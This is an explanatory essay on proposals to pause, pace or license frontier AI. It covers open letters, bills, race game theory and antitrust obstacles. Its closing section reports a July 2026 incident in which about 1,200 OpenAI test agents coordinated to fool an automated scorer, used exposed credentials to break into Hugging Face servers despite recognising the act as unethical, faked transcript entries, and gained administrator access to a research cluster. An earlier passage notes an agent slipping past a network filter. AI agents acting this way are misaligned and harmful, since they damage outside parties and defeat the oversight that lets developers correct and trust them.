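# Pausing or licensing frontier AI: the case for government intervention and the regulatory capture objection

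## What are governments being asked to do, and by whom?

Under proposals to pause or license frontier AI, governments would either temporarily halt development of the most capable AI models or require developers to get permission for it. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. By late 2026, professors, campaign groups, senators and the chief executives of the companies that build the models were all asking governments to step in. Their requests differed, and it is hard to judge any argument for or against "AI regulation" without separating them.

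A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is far behind the frontier now, and this constant change makes the term hard to define in law. Legislators usually rely on training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers using a huge body of data, and each adjustment takes operations, so the total rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, sets it at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second (roughly the pace of a good AI chip of 2023) would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need just under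 four months, so a developer would not cross the threshold by accident.

A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet know what the finished model will be able to do. But compute is only a stand-in for danger. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through models that its authors would have wanted to catch. Some legislators draw the line elsewhere: the Frontier Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would set its duties by a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

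### From safety plans to a ban

Ordered by how much they take out of a developer's hands, the requests run roughly as follows.

- A published safety plan sets out how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do on finding them. SB 53 already requires one from the largest developers.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell the government when a model does something dangerous. A mandatory version is among the leading proposals in Congress, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
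- An outside audit brings in a third-party evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer, to test its models or inspect its safety practices. The Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require audits and let a new Commerce Department official license the organisations that assess the companies.
- Approval before release, a form of licensing, keeps a model off the market until a regulator agrees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency to US senators in May 2023, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval for advanced systems, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).
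- Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, a request that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes.
- A temporary moratorium, or pause, is a legally binding halt to training or release above a stated level, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Irreplaceable, a campaign group that takes the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as its model, began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier development.
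- A permanent ban would outlaw superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. This is the headline demand of Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Actual bills combine different levels of intervention. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and after that a system of permits. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop a qualifying model and then approval to deploy it. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for firms. The Frontier Act, an audit bill, is mostly much milder, but it would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's development in the face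 of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Pacing is the hardest measure to rank by strength. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That wait is far gentler than any licensing regime, but pacing could also mean an international body with the power to slow every developer at once, which would be stronger than most licensing regimes.

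Among the more peripheral proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working means of shutting them down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a temporary moratorium on AI data centres rather than on models (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

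### Four public appeals

Most people met these ideas through open letters, which are more specific than their reputations suggest. The earliest, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols overseen by outside experts. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The signatories stated explicitly that they did not want AI development in general to stop.

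FLI lists 31,810 signatures on its open letter. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported over 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from the later removal of false or unverified names.

No leading company paused. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". In October it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a new letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. The campaigners were now asking for something less drastic that a legislature might pass.

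Some people signed the original letter without supporting a pause. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection, sending 143 emails in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought it was the wrong step even in principle. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway.

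The signatories the students interviewed wanted attention from developers, regulators and the public. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others were writing to regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," the roboticist Alan Winfield told the students. "Regulators will." Nearly everyone hoped to reach the public. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the concentration of power in a few firms.

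None of them wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed widely about the remedy. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted OpenAI to open its data and training methods to scrutiny, but not to stop its work. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, was open to size limits on models trained in certain domains. Vardi and a few others mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be too high.

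This was a course project without peer review. About a quarter of the people contacted replied, and they may well have been the ones with reservations to express. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because it comes from people explaining why they signed. It is a good reason to be careful with the totals on later letters, since a signature is decent evidence of alarm but much weaker evidence of support for the particular measure in the text.

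The second appeal avoided that problem by proposing no measure. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the day, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field. Within six months, Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety and President Biden had ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It is unclear how much the statement contributed to either the summit or the order.

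The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a much stronger demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar propose a ban without conditions for lifting it. FLI reported almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. An undated count on the statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, and FLI's list of its open letters, in a version from March 2026 or later, gives 134,015. The range of signatories is more informative than the total, since they include eight Nobel laureates, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

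The statement and the bill also use "superintelligence" differently. FLI means systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to its sponsors' summary, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is far lower, and the best models of late 2026 arguably already meet it. If so, the bill would outlaw existing products as well as hypothetical ones.

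The fourth appeal came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated AI development" means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The request is narrower than the headlines suggested. The signatories want it to be possible to slow down, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a stop or a pause.

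The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, nearly a quarter of the total. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number at 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison afterwards gave 1,324. Unusually for an employees' letter, some of the employers signed it too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

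### Who wants which

The signatories fall into two camps, with some overlap. Those asking for a ban or a full halt are mostly academics, campaigners and left-wing politicians. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley all signed both the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition. Russell told the Associated Press that building superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Sanders and Casar are critics of the industry, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs".

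AI companies are among those asking for audits, outside evaluators and pacing. Amodei's essay of September 2026, which Altman and Musk backed, proposes outside evaluators and coordinated pacing, though Outlook India noted that he was not calling for a moratorium. Legislators of both parties who want a workable bill also tend to support these measures, as do specialist groups such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer. FLI named researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the prominent supporters of its call for a prohibition, but did not name Altman, Amodei or Hassabis.

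Many leading AI companies have superintelligence as a stated goal, so a ban would forbid what they are trying to build. An audit would let them keep building it but add a cost, which a company with billions in revenue can bear more easily than a small rival. Professors and campaigners have no such product to lose, though their reputations and support from donors may depend on the danger being real. Auditors would gain work if audits were mandatory. These interests are different from the companies' and smaller.

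This division has exceptions. Musk backed a pause months before he launched xAI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, have endorsed the Sanders bill, although it evidently runs against their employers' commercial interests. These cases count against dismissing the whole movement as an industry front, as does the fact that most support for the harshest measures comes from outside the industry. However, the companies' chiefs mostly endorse measures that their businesses could survive, which is a reason not to take the companies' requests at face value.

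In September 2026, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant it as a reason to ignore AI leaders' warnings, but it leaves open whether the danger they describe is real. Whether government intervention in frontier AI is justified is a separate question from whom it would serve, because a company can ask for a rule out of self-interest and still be right that the public needs it.

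## Why can't the companies slow down on their own?

If frontier AI is as dangerous as its makers claim, they could stop building it. Economists usually explain why companies in that position often carry on by looking first at who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

An external cost is harm to people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that drifts over the houses of people who bought nothing from the factory. The owner does not pay for the smoke, so the factory makes more of it than the neighbours would accept. A small example from frontier AI came in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hugging Face had no part in the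 test. The damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Courts normally deal with external costs by making companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take every precaution that is worth its price. That incentive is too weak when the damage would exceed what the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. A $2 billion safety programme that removed the risk would therefore lose money for shareholders, even though it would prevent $10 billion in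 expected harm. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but few insurers could pay out a trillion dollars.

The public also knows much less than the developer. Outsiders judge a company by the models it has released, but its most capable ones may remain unreleased for months. About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so no customer or insurer could have judged the risk beforehand. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic concedes no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

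These problems justify some role for government without determining what it should be. A disclosure rule would reduce the information gap, but neither it nor compulsory insurance would require companies to slow down. The argument for controlling speed depends on how competition affects companies that want to be careful.

### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B can each hold back or race. The illustrative numbers below show the value of each outcome to the company itself, counting its profits and any harm it would suffer.

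| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3, when they could have had 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table does not include any further losses to the public from the race.

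Racing earns a company 2 extra points whatever the other company does, so a fine of 3 points makes holding back the better choice. A company that holds back then gets 6 points instead of 5 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. This works only if the regulator catches offenders. If it catches only half of them, the fine must exceed 4 points.

The companies could also police each other through a verified agreement. If the numbers are monthly payoffs and B starts racing for good once it discovers that A has cheated, A gains 2 for every month it goes unnoticed and loses 3 for every month afterwards. If A values each month's payoff 10% less than the previous month's, it comes out ahead by cheating once it can hide it for about nine months. If A discounts by 20% a month instead, a little over four months is enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models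 pacing between AI firms, gives the same qualitative result: the longer it takes for a firm's internal capabilities to become visible, the more attractive it is to break the agreement. This is the main reason for putting inspectors inside the companies.

Some people dispute the payoffs in the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is so risky for the racer that it is not in the racer's own interest. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) If the 8 in the table were a 5, A would hold back as long as B did, but would still race if B raced. Two companies in that position need assurance that the other will hold back more than they need fines. Much of the dispute over voluntary restraint is about which payoffs are more realistic.

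*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the classic treatment of races with more than two competitors. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each competitor in the model picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A competitor's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins, so cutting safety helps a competitor catch up. "Enmity" measures how much competitors mind losing, from 0, where a competitor is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than disaster.

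When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level no higher than its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. Extra competitors shrink the average lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two competitors and a sixth with five. At full enmity, the chance of disaster then rises from 67% to 83%.

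Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised the authors. Under the same assumptions, two competitors who know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50% chance of disaster instead of 67%. A company that can see a rival just behind it cuts safety almost to nothing, while one that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to do so. The exact percentages depend on the model's scale, so only the direction of the difference is meaningful.

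Inspectors could confirm that a company is keeping to its limits without telling rivals how capable its models are. This matters because *Racing to the Precipice* finds that competitors' knowledge of each other's capabilities can increase the danger, though the competitors in its model have no agreement to verify. The paper's finding that additional competitors can also increase the danger is more awkward for the case for regulation. If it is right, a safety regulator and a would-be monopolist could both want fewer competitors.

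### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was previously his AI czar, rejected the idea that the companies were trapped. In a post on 13 September 2026, after Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay, Sacks told the two men to "go ahead" if they wanted to pace frontier AI development (quoted in Townhall, 2026).

His main point was that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier. He wrote that they have a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability, and that they themselves claim their lead is widening as AI speeds up its own development. He admitted that he could not see what they saw in their labs. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support a decision to slow down, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

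Sacks said they should also stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way so that they could "form a cartel", that they needed an approval process overriding product liability, and that METR was independent. Amodei had proposed placing METR, a nonprofit evaluator, inside AI companies, but Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". He also saw no need for those evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier.

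He also did not accept that the companies' motive for slowing down was purely altruistic. A company whose model enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack would face enormous product liability, and customers already punish companies for models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face incident, trading some power for reliability was good business. He thought a slowdown would allow a better debate about regulation than Sanders's proposal to "shut it all down" would, although China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. But if the companies demanded their preferred rules in exchange for slowing down, it would look like blackmail. Slowing down without that condition would earn them goodwill, and if they did not slow down, he would conclude that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

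Sacks is saying, in effect, that liability and customers have already lowered the payoff for racing in the table. He is at least partly right, since a company that sells to banks and hospitals needs a model that follows instructions. But customers punish the harm they can see in products they use, and the July attack came from a test of a mostly unreleased model. Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only up to the value of the company's assets, so it is a good deterrent against a billion-dollar accident but a weak one against a trillion-dollar accident.

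Those who think voluntary restraint is not enough have three replies, and the most familiar is that followers catch up. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, the two companies in Sacks's duopoly would lose their lead within a few months even if they halted together, unless the followers depend on copying them. They would have longer if the lead is widening, as Sacks says, though he took that claim from companies whose word he otherwise distrusts.

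A voluntary slowdown is also hard to verify, because a company can announce one and keep training in private. Amodei therefore wants evaluators with employee-like access, and he compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the money comes from funders who are invested in Anthropic, the evaluators' independence is doubtful. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will soon apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Karpf is a critic of Amodei, but his objection supports a government role, because it implies that companies cannot make their own promises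 credible.

A voluntary agreement binds only those who join. Amodei prefers regulation of all US frontier companies because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a line that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes as evidence against him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more generally that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes would count as frontier developers, so the figure is better evidence of how widely people share the ambition than of how many companies a pause would have to include.

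### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work during the year without asking for permission. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported in August that the pause covered training intended for deployment and lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it wrote that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

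OpenAI went further in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Within days, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

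These episodes do support Sacks's argument. Customers reject models that go beyond their instructions, and OpenAI held one back without any new law. But each pause followed misbehaviour that the company had already seen in its own systems. None began because capabilities in general were advancing too fast, which is the problem pacing is supposed to address. The completed pauses lasted weeks, and a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of a four-month lead. The companies have shown that they will stop to fix a problem, but it is unclear whether either would give up its competitive position.

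The best evidence on that question is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what safeguards more capable models require. Anthropic had pledged in it to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the table's terms, the company had promised to hold back whatever B did, then withdrew the promise for the case in which B races.

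Four months later, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company would behave this way if the race model were correct, and the statement is hard to reconcile with the view that liability and customer demand already make companies cautious enough. A skeptic would add that the offer doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until someone builds a way to verify that other developers have slowed down.

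### When slowing down together is illegal

Sacks ended by telling the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Such an agreement could expose them to legal action. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a pact to release fewer or weaker models looks very much like one.

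An agreement between AI companies to slow down may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that such bidding would endanger public safety. The justices called that defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards an agreement on AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out, with triple damages at stake.

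The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it runs little risk under Section 1. A formal pact between companies carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor, who would test its models and trigger a pause if one failed. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. But the features that make a pause effective, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

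On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was coordination. They argue that Amodei made an offer by proposing a slowdown in public, and that Altman accepted it by endorsing the proposal. Whatever its merits, the case shows that companies risk being sued over a slowdown even before they have signed anything.

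Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, and he thought it would help if officials mediated the talks. Miller (2026), an antitrust lawyer, describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for the safety talks his company was already holding with Anthropic and Google.

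Critics oppose the request for an antitrust exemption for different reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and argue for structuring safety talks without an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspects that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption are trying to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, formerly the Justice Department's top antitrust official, maintains that no exemption is needed because the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating at all.

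AI companies have a good precedent for some joint safety work. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Most of the panel of antitrust experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and their most common answer was that official guidance would still be useful. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

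But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements on pace, capabilities or release dates. A narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has the same limit. It would protect sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The critics are right that the companies need no waiver to warn each other about dangers, but their case is weaker if they mean that competitors can already agree to slow down.

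Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage companies from cooperating even where cooperation is probably lawful. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of joint security work, and that the obstacle may be greater for startups with little money for legal review. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear may deter even demonstrably beneficial projects. Clear guidance would remove much of the fear without exempting anyone from the law, and the two agencies opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors in February 2026.

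Felstead thinks the cleanest way to achieve an actual slowdown is a law requiring frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The law would also bind companies that don't want to slow down, and it could impose the penalty that is missing from the two-company race. But he considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

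## What is the argument for a moratorium?

Competition may explain why AI companies won't slow down without a law, but it is not evidence that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. The case for a moratorium needs four further claims.

1. Continued development of frontier AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe.
2. Methods for controlling and checking models lag behind what the models can do.
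3. Developers and governments would use the time gained to close that gap.
4. The expected harm that a pause prevents is greater than the cost of getting AI's benefits later.

If any of these four claims is badly wrong, the argument fails. They also trade off against one another, since a small risk can still justify a pause that works well and has few downsides. Someone could accept all four and still oppose a moratorium because they think no government could enforce it or that foreign rivals would ignore it.

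### How likely is a catastrophe?

Supporters of a moratorium mostly worry about two kinds of catastrophe. Someone could use a capable model to make a biological weapon or attack essential computer systems, or a developer could lose control of a system that then pursues aims nobody gave it. Neither has happened on a catastrophic scale, so estimates of the odds rest on judgement.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports lower numbers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists gave a median 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters,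 people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38%. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates.

Both exercises predate the AI agents of 2026, which have alarmed some people in the industry. Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

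Careful people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of ten, so nobody has a reliable way to measure it. AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a year or two. Critics can fairly say that the claim of substantial risk rests on opinion, as does any confident claim that the risk is negligible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts the danger but objects to treating it as a fixed probability, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He says the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks become very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Amodei asserts this more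 than he argues for it. Thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the standards that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

Amodei is surely right that the risk depends on what developers do. There is still a case for intervention, because every developer near the frontier has to be careful, including those under the most pressure to hurry. A stronger objection is that a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. A model would have to be capable of enormous harm and act against its instructions, and the people defending against it would have to fail. The events of July 2026 are good evidence about whether models act against their instructions, but much weaker evidence about the other two conditions.

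### What OpenAI's agents did in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each task gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told the agents to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Nobody told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI meant them to work without contact with one another or open internet access.

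Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that an agent cannot exploit 30 to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 of 898 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

The discussion began on 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found it, and more than 50 joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they began looking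 for a way to fool the scorer.

This became a large joint project. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others acted as recruiters. When an agent had little of its budget left, they pressured it to run experiments that would probably ruin its own task but give the group useful information.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, and over 90% of the 533 already active on the message board joined quickly. According to OpenAI, they reached 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this could have improved their results, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag.

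The most worrying evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which developers record as a model works. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment but joined it to help the group. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent replied with "GO" and a six-minute deadline. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. Those fakes were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

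OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, during training. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. After the overloaded package server failed on 4 July, OpenAI removed the agents' access, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. By then, the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

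The broad sequence is well supported, but the agents' motives are less certain. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says a primary reason was to find ready-made solutions. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them.

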